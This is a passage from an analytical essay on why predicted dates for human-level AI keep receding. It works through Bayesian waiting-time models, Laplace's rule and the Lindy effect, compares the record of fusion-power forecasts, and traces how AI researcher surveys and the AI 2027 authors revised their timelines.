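To turn these weights into a forecast, she averages the chance of waiting t more years over all the possible rates. If a = 1, the average is

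∫ (b + T) e^(−(b+T)λ) × e^(−λt) dλ = (b + T) ÷ (b + T + t)

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. For any other a, the result is the same fraction raised to the power a. Setting it equal to one half gives

median wait = (b + T)(2^(1/a) − 1)

With a = 1 and b = 20, the median remaining wait is 20 years at the start and 80 years after 60 years of waiting. By then, her average estimate of the rate has fallen from 5% a year to 1.25%, and the chance she gives to a rate below 1% has risen from 18% to 55%. If she had started in 1956, she would have predicted 1976 at first and 2096 by 2016.

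Her predicted date therefore moves later by more than a year for every year that passes. Under the formula, the shift is 2^(1/a) years, which is two years when a = 1. The table uses values of b that give every forecaster an initial wait of twenty years.

| Certainty about the rate | Median wait after 20 years | Median wait after 60 years | Slope | Chance of 60 years without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
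| a = 0.5 | 80 | 200 | 4 | 32% |
| a = 1 | 40 | 80 | 2 | 25% |
| a = 2 | 28 | 45 | 1.41 | 20% |
| a = 10 | 21 | 24 | 1.07 | 14% |
| Rate known exactly | 20 | 20 | 1 | 12.5% |

People usually complain that predictions of AI keep receding, but for an uncertain forecaster who has seen nothing but time pass, a slope of 1, meaning that her date moves one year later each year, is surprisingly slow. Her slope is close to 1 only if she is about as sure as the forecaster with a = 10, whose standard deviation for the rate is about a third of her average rate.

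Alternatively, she may have seen enough progress to offset the waiting. With a = 1 and b = 20, progress in the first twenty years would have to double her estimate of the rate to bring her forecast back to twenty years. Over sixty years, it would have to quadruple the estimate. If so, she should be able to name the developments responsible.

### Laplace's rule and the Lindy effect

The lengthening forecast is closely related to a result by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) calls the oldest Bayesian account of this kind of reasoning after Bayes's own. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the last n days. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of this chance was equally likely beforehand.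 Under these assumptions, the probability is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied the rule to artificial general intelligence, counting each year of AI research since 1956 as a failed trial. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year was 1/66, and the chance by 2036 was about 20%. The rule gives a chance of 65 ÷ (65 + m) of failing for another m years, so the median wait in 2020 was 65 years.

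Davidson did not trust these figures. Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, even though it is common knowledge that ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial, and rises to 99% if a trial lasts a month instead of a year. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, proposed a correction for applying the rule to stretches of time. If an event has not happened in n years, the corrected chance that it happens in the next m years is m ÷ (n + m), so the median wait is another n years.

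A wait equal to the time already elapsed is also one version of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more. Here, what has lasted is the absence of human-level AI. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the effect can arise even if the hazard rate never changes. Ord's example is a radioactive isotope whose half-life nobody knows. The isotope stays the same as time passes, but a long wait without decay suggests to an observer that its half-life is long.

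The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same estimate without a hazard rate. If you come across something at a random point in its life, there is a 50% chance that it is in the first half, so it has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. When Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, he used this kind of reasoning to predict that it would stand for another 2.66 to 24 years, and it fell twenty years later.

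Ord shows that this estimate is too high as often as it is too low, whatever you apply it to. That is true even for human lives, where the estimate is terrible because it predicts ten more years for a ten-year-old and ninety more for a ninety-year-old. It is a sensible estimate for someone who knows only how long a thing has lasted, but an AI researcher knows much more.

The lengthening also has a limit if the forecaster is sure that the rate is above some minimum. Ord finds that the Lindy effect then eventually fades. A minimum of 1% a year, for example, would keep the median wait below 69 years. But to keep it at or below twenty years, she would have to be sure that the rate was at least 3.5%, which requires much the same confidence as before.

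### Davidson's priors

To avoid the faults of Laplace's rule, Davidson chose the chance of success in the first year himself. He called the result a "semi-informative prior" because it uses a little outside information, such as how long other scientific fields took to reach their main goals, but nothing about how close today's AI is to AGI. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is

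1 ÷ (γ + n/α)

where 1/γ is the chance in the first trial. The number α controls how fast the forecaster learns from failure, and it plays the same role as a in the gamma model.

Davidson chose α by asking which revisions seemed sensible. If you start with a chance of 1/100 a year and then see a hundred failures, α = 10 lowers your estimate only to 1/110. He thought that was too small a change after a run of failures that had about a 37% chance of happening. With α = 0.1 the estimate falls to 1/1100, which he thought was far too large a change. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1, which in the gamma model correspond to slopes of 4 and 2 respectively, far from a constant horizon. He also rejected outright treating the rate as known, because a forecaster who did so would be just as hopeful about the next year after 10,000 years of failure.

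His central choice for the first-year probability was 1/300. With α = 1, the median wait would have been 299 years in 1956 and 363 years in 2020. The wait grows by only about a fifth in those 64 years because someone who expected to wait centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. So an uncertain forecaster's horizon can stay nearly constant if it is much longer than the time she has been waiting, but a twenty-year horizon is too short for that.

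Davidson got a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 by counting years alone. He raised his central estimate to 8%, implying a shorter wait, after including the growth in researchers and computing power. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

He also reserved some probability for AGI being impossible, 10% in his central estimate, whereas Laplace's rule gives no chance to failures continuing forever. That much doubt would make the forecast recede even for the forecaster who is sure that the rate is 3.5% if AI is possible. If she had started with a 10% chance that AI would never arrive, her median wait would have been 23 years in 1956 and 83 years in 2016. By 2020 she would have thought it more likely than not that AI would never arrive.

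### When effort grows

All of these calculations count a year in the 1960s as equal to a year in the 2010s, although many more people worked on AI in the later decade. But even a rising chance of success does not necessarily stop the forecast wait from growing. Ord shows that if the hazard rate rises in proportion to time, but nobody knows how steeply, the median wait is about 41% of the time already elapsed, so it still grows. The wait stops growing only if the hazard rate grows exponentially.

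Research effort sometimes grows exponentially. Suppose that each year of one researcher's work has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. A very uncertain forecaster would then apply the Lindy estimate to work instead of time, and expect AGI when total work has doubled. The effective number of American researchers in all fields grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, according to figures Davidson cites. At that rate, total work doubles in about 16 years, so the forecaster would keep saying "sixteen years" for as long as the growth continued. The number of AI papers published grew by 11.4% a year over two decades, and at that rate the forecast would be about six years.

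A commenter on Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines* reached a similar result with an argument like Gott's. If the number of people interested in AI timing grows exponentially, the typical one lives only one doubling time before AI arrives.

By counting every researcher's year equally, a forecaster can keep a constant horizon of about the right length without knowing the rate. But Davidson thought this unreasonable, because the forecaster would be just as confident about the next year after a thousand years of growing effort and failure. He preferred to give the same unknown chance of success to each 1% increase in the total work done so far, which fits his view that the amount of work needed is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. With steady exponential growth, every year contains the same number of these increases, so the wait lengthens, as it did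 when he counted calendar years.

Even someone who rejects Davidson's version should say "sixteen years" only while research keeps growing at that pace. When funding and interest collapsed in the AI winters, such a forecaster should have predicted a longer wait.

Growing effort is also indirect evidence, because it measures what goes into research, not what comes out. In a paper that MIRI's *New Paper* introduces, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen took this into account. Instead of forecasting when AGI will arrive, they forecast when researchers will have a clear idea of how much more progress it needs. They recommended a Pareto distribution for that forecast, which produces the Lindy effect. Once researchers have that clear idea, they no longer need to base a forecast on how long they have waited.

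### Why she can't correct for the delay in advance

A forecaster shouldn't move her date later just because she knows it will probably slip. Suppose 1,000 players roll the die, each expecting to succeed on roll 20. About 50 succeed on the first roll, 19 rolls earlier than expected. The other 950 now expect to succeed on roll 21, one roll later than before. The revisions cancel, since 50 × 19 = 950 × 1. Each player's expected revision before the roll is therefore zero, even though her forecast will very probably slip.

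Human-level AI did not arrive in 1970 or 1990, so our record contains only small revisions toward later dates. These are balanced by large revisions toward earlier dates in the possible histories where it did arrive. We should therefore expect the forecasts we see before the event to keep slipping, even if every forecaster reasoned perfectly.

The cancellation is exact for the average date but not for the median. When the rate is very uncertain, as with a = 1, a small chance of an extremely long wait makes the average date infinitely far away. The argument still works for the probability of arrival by a fixed year. With a = 1 and b = 20, the chance of AI within twenty years is 50%. There is a one-in-three chance that it arrives in the first ten years, in which case the probability becomes 100%. Otherwise the forecaster lowers it to 25%. The weighted average is 1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 25% = 50%,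 the same as her original forecast.

So a forecaster must lower her probability when AI fails to arrive, or her probabilities become inconsistent. Davidson illustrates this with a button that may or may not make a sound. Alex is 50% confident that each press has an even chance of making one, and 50% confident that the button never will. If he never revises these views, he gives every press a 25% chance, which implies a 58% chance of hearing a sound within three presses. But he also gives a 50% chance to the button always being silent. Someone could exploit the contradiction by offering him bets that he is certain to lose overall. A forecaster makes the same mistake if she is unsure whether AI is easy or hard to build and keeps predicting "twenty years" without taking into account the decades that have passed without it.

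### One forecaster or many

If one person keeps the same horizon for a few years, that is almost no evidence about whether they are updating sensibly. With a = 1, a forecast of 20 years should grow to 25 after five years of waiting, and rounding could easily hide the change. Between 1959 and 1970, I. J. Good made predictions that were 20, 16 and 24 years ahead. A forecaster with a = 2 who started at 20 years in 1959 would have reached 25 by 1970, so even this well-documented case is compatible with sensible updating, though his predictions were for slightly different events.

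A forecast that has stayed twenty years away for several decades is harder to defend. The forecaster might be certain of the arrival rate, or might have seen enough progress or growth in effort to offset the evidence from the delay. If she can give neither reason, she is probably repeating a number or failing to learn from the delay. We can't tell which from her AI forecasts alone, because human-level AI arrives only once. If she had also said "twenty years" about forty other technologies, about half of them should have arrived within that time.

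Most forecasts in the record come from different people, and a group's average horizon can stay constant even when no member's does. Suppose that researchers enter a field at a steady rate and stay for forty years. Each follows the formula with a = 1 and b = 20 but counts only the years since she joined, so her forecast starts at twenty years and reaches sixty by the time she retires. The average is always forty. Each year, every researcher's predicted date moves two years later, while the average date moves only one. Their mistake is ignoring the failures from before they joined, not anchoring to a number.

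Sometimes it is reasonable to ignore earlier failures. Davidson's framework lets the forecaster choose when serious attempts began, and one of his options is 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. If the chance of success in the first year of attempts is 1/50, starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 19%. A researcher who thinks only the newest method could have worked has a similar reason to start counting when people began to use it.

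But if every generation restarts the count for its own method, the abandoned methods also count as failed trials. Laplace's rule gives the first method generous even odds of success, but after three failures it gives the fourth only one chance in five.

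## Is fusion power a case of the same pattern?

Physicists have joked for decades that fusion power, electricity from joining light atomic nuclei as the sun does, is always thirty years away. Platt's law is almost the same joke about AI. Fusion is better documented because its researchers have published construction plans with dates and budgets since the 1970s, and someone has counted their forecasts.

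### Forty-five publications

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected estimates of the wait for fusion from 45 publications dated 1985 to 2022. They separated demonstration plants, the first to send fusion power to the grid, from commercial plants. They concluded that the joke was wrong, "technically speaking". Thirty years before the study, scientists put fusion 19.3 years away. Their estimate was 28.3 years a decade later, 27.8 years a decade after that, and 17.8 years at the time of the study.

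These waits are points on a curve that Takeda and colleagues fitted to the forecasts for demonstration plants, not averages of the forecasts made at each date. Adding each wait to its year gives the implied date for a demonstration plant.

| Year | Years away, from the curve | Implied date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

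Over the thirty years, the wait shortened by only a year and a half, so the predicted date moved about 0.95 years later for each year that passed (a slope of 0.95). This nearly matches the joke, except that the wait was about twenty years instead of thirty. In the last decade, however, the date stayed at 2040, a slope of 0.

The figure for 1992 has very little support. The list contains only one forecast for a demonstration plant from before 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away", and the past tense suggests that its author was describing an older belief. The curve is also a parabola, so it must fall on both sides of its 2006 peak. Extending it would put fusion zero years away in about 1981 and again in about 2031.

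Takeda and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the forecasts. The predicted wait shrank by 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and by 4.3 years per decade for a commercial plant. (One sentence of the article swaps these two figures, but refitting the line to the listed demonstration forecasts shows that the article's table is right.) This means that with each passing year, the predicted date moved about 0.75 years later for a demonstration plant and 0.57 years later for a commercial plant.

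Neither trend is statistically significant. If the wait had not been changing, slopes at least this far from zero would appear about one time in five for demonstration plants (p = 0.21) and one time in six for commercial ones (p = 0.17). For commercial plants, the 95% range for the slope of the predicted year is about −0.05 to 1.19, so the data are compatible with both a fixed predicted year (a slope of 0) and a fixed wait (a slope of 1).

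The curves fit better than the straight lines, accounting for 34% rather than 7% of the variation in the demonstration forecasts and 45% rather than 8% in the commercial ones. Both curves are statistically significant. They suggest that forecasters grew more pessimistic until the early 2000s and more optimistic afterwards. The 22 demonstration forecasts from 2000 onwards support the later shift towards optimism. A straight line through them falls by almost six years per decade, and chance would produce so steep a slope less than one time in fifty. But if we also leave out one vague forecast from 2004, of 26 to 66 years, the line falls by about four years per decade, and chance would produce a slope that steep about one time in sixteen.

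### Counting the joke as a forecast

At least twelve of the 49 waits in the list come from sentences that repeat the joke, including eleven of the 26 waits for commercial plants. Takeda and colleagues included them on the assumption that an author who quotes a number probably agrees with it. The assumption is wrong for a 2011 book that they counted as a forecast of fifty years, because the book was intended to dispel the notion that fusion is always fifty years away. They also counted a 2018 chapter that Takeda co-wrote, which calls the joke a "longstanding quip".

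The number of years in the joke has also changed in this list, from 25 or 30 in 1986 to 50 from 1996 to 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018. Without these entries, the decline for commercial plants is steeper, at about six years per decade, but still not significant because only 15 forecasts remain.

Other entries are old forecasts with new dates. The 2005 and 2012 editions of one popular book both predict that a plant will supply the grid "within 30 years", so the predicted year moved from 2035 to 2042 with the new edition. In May 2026, Takeda told Gizmodo for *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* that scientists now believe fusion is 17.8 years away, but that was his figure for 2022. Counting from 2026 moves the predicted year from 2040 to 2044.

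Takeda, who co-founded a fusion company, also described a poll of 4,000 members of the Japanese public. The poll asked how long it would be until fusion first generated electricity, and the most common answer, chosen by 27%, was "within 10 years". He worried that people were beginning to expect fusion before the industry was ready to build it.

All 41 forecasts in the 2023 list that give the wait as a single number use either a round number of years or a round calendar year. Thirty of the waits are multiples of ten, compared with the four or so expected if final digits were evenly spread. Two more are 25 years. The other nine are the distances to 2030, 2035, 2040 or 2050, as Takeda and colleagues coded them. But engineers with a detailed construction schedule also aim for years like 2040.

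### If the money comes

Fusion researchers usually blame the delay on a lack of money. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan argues that governments funded fusion at a "sub-critical level" for much of that time. He directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, so he has an interest in making this argument, but a fifty-year-old document supports it.

The US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which then ran the American fusion programme, published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* in 1976. Its planners knew that Congress and the White House would decide the budget, so they described five levels of effort, with a different date for each. Costs are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 until the demonstration plant starts.

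| Level of effort | Demonstration plant | Years from 1976 | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | about 1990 | 14 | $20.1 billion |
| Accelerated | early to mid-1990s | 15–19 | $14.8 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | 22 | $15.5 billion |
| Moderately expanding | about 2005 | 29 | $16.2 billion |
| Basic research only | perhaps never | – | – |

The three middle schedules cost nearly the same in total, so the date depended mostly on how quickly the money arrived.

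Fusion power has not arrived. In 1980 Congress passed an act that called for a demonstration plant by about 2000. Dean, who had chaired the task force behind the 1976 plan, recounts in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that the government never carried out the act. *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from the American think tank IFP, reports that since US funding peaked in the 1980s, it has been below the lowest of the plan's five funding levels. People in the field call that lowest level "fusion never".

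The same thing happened in the 1990s. The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990) proposed a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040 if funding rose immediately. According to Dean, the committee assumed that the annual budget would grow from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996. Congress provided $244 million in 1996.

ERDA's planners predicted a plant by 1998 only if the government paid for the aggressive schedule. It didn't, so nobody knows whether they were right. Someone who remembers only the dates will still see two failed forecasts and a target that moved 27 years later in 14 years. The funding condition is easily lost, as it was when Takeda and colleagues took the 2025 target from the journal version of Dean's history and recorded it as a 2005 forecast of a twenty-year wait. The target actually dated from 1990, when it was 35 years away, and Dean had mentioned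 it while explaining that the money never came.

Conditional forecasts and anchored forecasts can both recede by one year per year. If a fusion plant will take 22 years from the day the money arrives, it stays 22 years away until the money arrives. But a conditional forecast changes when its conditions change. ERDA's date ranged from 1990 to "perhaps never", depending on the budget its planners assumed. Planners anchored on "twenty years" would have adjusted the date too little for each budget.

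To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a forecaster has to include the chance that the condition will be met. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planner in 1976 gave a 50% chance of a plant by 1998 with aggressive funding and 5% without it, and thought Congress was 40% likely to provide that funding. Her overall chance was 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5%, or 23%. She could sincerely defend the 1998 schedule and still bet against a plant by that year. After Congress had refused once or twice, she should have lowered the 40%, but she could have kept her estimate that a plant would take 22 years once aggressive funding began.

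This defence works only for forecasters who stated the condition beforehand, because anyone can add one after a forecast has failed. Carlos Romero Talamás, who founded a fusion start-up, told Gizmodo that optimism about having fusion within a few years "implies" adequate and sustained funding. ERDA put its condition in writing, but most of the statements in Takeda and colleagues' list mention no budget.

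### Delays that money does not explain

Some forecasts failed for other reasons. In the early 1950s, the Princeton physicist Lyman Spitzer planned to find out within four years whether controlled fusion was possible and, if so, to have essentially a prototype power reactor running within a decade. American funding rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958, IFP reports, but the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion occurs escaped much faster than Spitzer had predicted.

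Laser fusion was harder than expected too. John Nuckolls, a pioneer of the field, estimated in the 1960s that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would ignite the fuel. Kim Budil, who now directs the laboratory where Nuckolls worked, said at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that the first successful ignition took two million joules.

The international fusion reactor ITER was funded, but its start date still slipped. When construction began in 2006, its builders expected to start it up in 2016. By 2024 the date was 2035, so the wait had grown from ten years to eleven, while the official cost had risen from about $5 billion to $22 billion. This happened because the builders underestimated the project, not because they lacked money or had a habit of saying "thirty years".

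Private investors have recently put much more money into fusion, which allows a rough test of the funding explanation. The Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, regularly asks companies when fusion will supply the grid. In 2021, 71% thought the 2030s achievable, The Engineer reported. The share expecting it by the end of the 2030s was 93% in 2022, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and 89% in 2024, when the Fusion Industry Association (2024) wrote that it had not seen timelines slip. World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* (2025) reports that a year later the share was 84%, and the share expecting fusion by 2035 had fallen from 70% to 53%.

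Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) gives the latest share as 71% and describes confidence as having grown since 2021. The Engineer's figure shows no growth over that period, and confidence is well below its 2022 level.

Expectations have therefore slipped a little while funding has risen, the opposite of what we would expect if money were the only obstacle. But this is a weak test, because the number of companies surveyed grew from 23 to 56 and the newcomers may be more cautious. Funding is also still far short of what companies say they need. In the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025), companies estimated that they needed a total of over $77 billion more to bring their first plants online, about eight times what the industry had raised so far.

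### The elapsed time

The plasma physicist Peter Turchi remembers the predicted wait for a reactor growing, rather than staying constant as it does in the joke. When the research programmes were ten years old, the reactor was ten years away, and after thirty years it was thirty years away. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, concluded that "the only time scale is the elapsed time". This pattern is the Lindy effect, and it would move the predicted date two years later every year.

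Turchi was relying on sixty years of memory, but several documents fit his claim. The US government began funding fusion in 1951. ERDA's main schedule put a demonstration plant 22 years away when the programme was 25 years old, and the 1990 committee put one 35 years away when the programme was 39. Takeda and colleagues list a 1998 forecast that commercial fusion was at least fifty years away, made after 47 years of research, and a 2012 forecast of sixty years, made after 61. They also list much shorter forecasts from the same period, so the fit is loose.

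It fails after that. By 2022 the programme was 71 years old, and the two commercial forecasts from that year have midpoints 18 and 28 years ahead. Forecasters may have learned something from better magnets and successful experiments. But one of those forecasts is the stated aim of 38 private companies, which need investors to believe the wait will be short.

### From fusion to AI

Fusion fits Muehlhauser's suggestion that people who see no clear path to a technology place it 10 to 50 years away. Of the 49 waits in Takeda and colleagues' list, 45 are that long, using midpoints for predictions given as a range. Eighteen (37%) are between 15 and 25 years, almost the same share as in Armstrong and Sotala's collection of AI predictions. The match is partly luck, because the fusion figure depends on the mix of demonstration and commercial plants. Still, predictions of other technologies also cluster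 around twenty years, so explanations that depend on something special about AI, such as the hope that it will defeat death, look weaker.

The fusion and AI records also share a weakness, in that the predicted dates seem to recede partly because writers repeated old forecasts. The fusion book's new edition pushed back its forecast, much as later writers pushed back Simon's by misdating it.

The funding defence is harder to apply to AI. Money for AI did collapse in later decades, but Simon attached no budget to his prediction, so nobody can show that his date depended on funding. Cotra's model is the closest AI equivalent of ERDA's plan, but a lack of money cannot explain its error, because companies spent roughly what she had assumed.

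## Did forecasts move when AI advanced?

Unlike fusion researchers, AI researchers have had many breakthroughs to react to. A program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A forecaster who kept saying "twenty years" over that decade would have moved her date from 2036 to 2046, although the evidence should have led her to bring it forward or at least leave it unchanged.

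### The AI Impacts rounds

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, using almost identical questions. For each of the first three surveys, the table gives the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Conferences and journals covered | Predicted year | Horizon in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
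| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 2061 | 45 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2 | 2060 | 38 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 2047 | 24 |

The predicted year hardly moved between the first two rounds, so the slope is about −0.2. An uncertain forecaster should move her date later as years pass without human-level AI. If she began with a median wait of 45 years and followed the gamma formula with a = 1, she would have said 2073 by 2022. The medians don't show whether researchers who still said 2060 had seen enough progress to cancel this thirteen-year delay or were repeating a familiar year.

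The date then moved thirteen years earlier in about fifteen months. The larger sample doesn't seem to be the reason, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four added venues gave similar answers to those from the original two. Among respondents who had to name a number of years, the expected wait also fell by far more than chance would plausibly explain (p = 0.0001). Between the two surveys, researchers saw ChatGPT, but they also saw a lot of publicity, including two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI.

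The researchers' answers about narrower tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the 50% date came forward by an average of one year, and for 11 of them it moved later. The wait for machines that can do everything had shrunk by more than a third. If the wait for a typical task, expected in ten years, had shrunk in the same proportion, its date would have come forward by two to three years. They therefore changed their forecasts more for the distant goal than for the steps towards it. This could be a sign of excitement, but it could also be sensible. ChatGPT mainly showed that one system can handle many kinds of task, which matters more for a forecast about every task than for one about laundry.

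Researchers in 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks in the first survey, although their date for AI doing every task was fourteen years earlier. Part of this may come from the survey's questions. AI Impacts kept asking about tasks that AI could arguably do already, and respondents couldn't give a wait of less than zero years. A researcher who had expected AI to manage a task in 2020, and in 2023 was still unconvinced that it had, could only name a later year.

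In the fourth round, in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date was about 2054. That was thirty years ahead, the same wait as in Platt's law, but OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution after 21 months. A forecaster who gave the event the same chance each year, with a median of thirty years, would have given it a 4% chance of happening that soon.

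The surveys show one large shift towards earlier dates, between 2022 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the shift since Müller and Bostrom's survey as consistent, but the figures don't support that. The most-cited scientists gave 2050 in 2013, and the 2016 survey gave a later date, 2061. The 2016 survey also set a harder test, which may explain the difference.

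### Panels and public forecasts

AI Impacts contacts a new set of recent authors for each round, so some of the movement could come from who answers. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this by surveying the same panel, LEAP, repeatedly. In spring 2026 it asked the panel about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AI forecasts, gives the median date as 2050.

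How far opinion has moved depends on which earlier forecast is compared with LEAP's 2050. The slope is 0 against the most-cited scientists' 2050 from 2013, 1 against the AI Impacts date of 2047 from 2023 (both horizons are 24 years), and −2.5 against the 2022 date of 2060. The definitions differ too much for any of these comparisons to be reliable. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and a tenth of the rest, so most people should expect it to be met sooner than the AI Impacts one, which makes 2050 surprisingly late. Haste probably doesn't explain the late date, since *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their reasoning at length.

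Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved much further. In 2020 their median forecast for a general AI system was around fifty years away. By the end of 2024 it was 2031, about six years away, so the predicted year had moved forward by roughly four decades in four years. The site's definition is fairly strict, since it includes a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. However, anyone can join the site, and the forecasters in 2024 were not all the same people as in 2020.

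Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared his and others' predictions with what happened. METR, which appears in the table, is an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
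| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | 3 hours long by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Both of Todd's scores were above the panel's averages, so most of the panel's forecasts were further off. Experts as a group did better than superforecasters and the public, but they too underestimated how fast AI would advance. The forecasts that held up were that AI would have little effect on economic growth or employment by now. An expert who cares mainly about those effects could reasonably have kept a distant date for AGI.

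His explanation of his errors comes close to describing anchoring. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster who can't choose between two plausible trends should do something like that. But if nearly all forecasters did it and nearly all erred in the same direction, their forecasts moved with the evidence too slowly because they gave the old trend too much weight.

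### The AI 2027 authors

Few forecasters have published as many dated revisions as the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research. After news articles misreported their median forecasts, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which traces how those medians moved. The table shows Daniel Kokotajlo's medians, with the group's later updates added.

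| Date of forecast | Event | Median date | Horizon in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | AGI | 2027 | 5 |
| February 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 3 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 3 |
| August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | over 4 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | 4 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | 2 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | over 2 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | about 1 |

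An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher exists once the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Neither is quite human-level AI, so the forecasts in the lower half of the table are not a direct continuation of those in the upper half.

From 2022 to August 2025, Kokotajlo's forecasts always put AGI about two to five years away. He kept to 2027 for about three years, until it was only about two years away, and then moved the date later twice within seven months. He based the first change on an argument from two colleagues that AI would still have large gaps to close after mastering the benchmarks, though he suspected that a recent slowdown in one kind of training had influenced his intuitions. Between the first and last forecasts,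 his date moved later by an average of about 0.8 years per year, so someone who saw only those two would wrongly conclude that he always says "four or five years".

In 2026 Kokotajlo reversed direction, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought his date for an automated coder forward by more than a year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, added a method that can be checked by hand. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the level for an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, so the coder arrives after 21 months, in the spring of 2028. The date depends most on the doubling time. Surveys of Anthropic's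 staff suggested about three and a half months, which would move the date to late 2027, but Kokotajlo chose a longer figure partly out of respect for two other researchers' judgment.

Two more methods, based on revenue and on METR's task lengths, gave nearly the same date. Kokotajlo took their agreement as a reason for more confidence, although he had chosen the inputs to all three methods. The group acknowledged that its members might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm" what they already believed. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but one of them, Eli Lifland, had already seen the output of the simple uplift calculation. Few forecasters disclose this much. Yudkowsky raised the same suspicion of bias about Cotra's report on biological anchors.

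The August update also changed what some members were forecasting. They had been estimating when AI would actually arrive, and now, like the other members, they estimate when it would arrive if nobody deliberately slowed it down. These forecasts are conditional, like the American fusion planners' dates, so they would not be proved wrong if a government slowed AI development.

The largest revision came three months later. METR had estimated that AI was advancing at Anthropic about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November 2026. The forecasters all now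 expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. They give chances of 35% to 65% that, before 2028, AI will at least match top experts at virtually all cognitive work, which is their milestone closest to human-level AI.

Habit could not have produced this record, because the dates moved in both directions and the biggest move followed a specific surprise. But that is a big move to base mainly on one estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and a speed-up of 1.3 would leave much less to explain.

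### Do company leaders always say two to five years?

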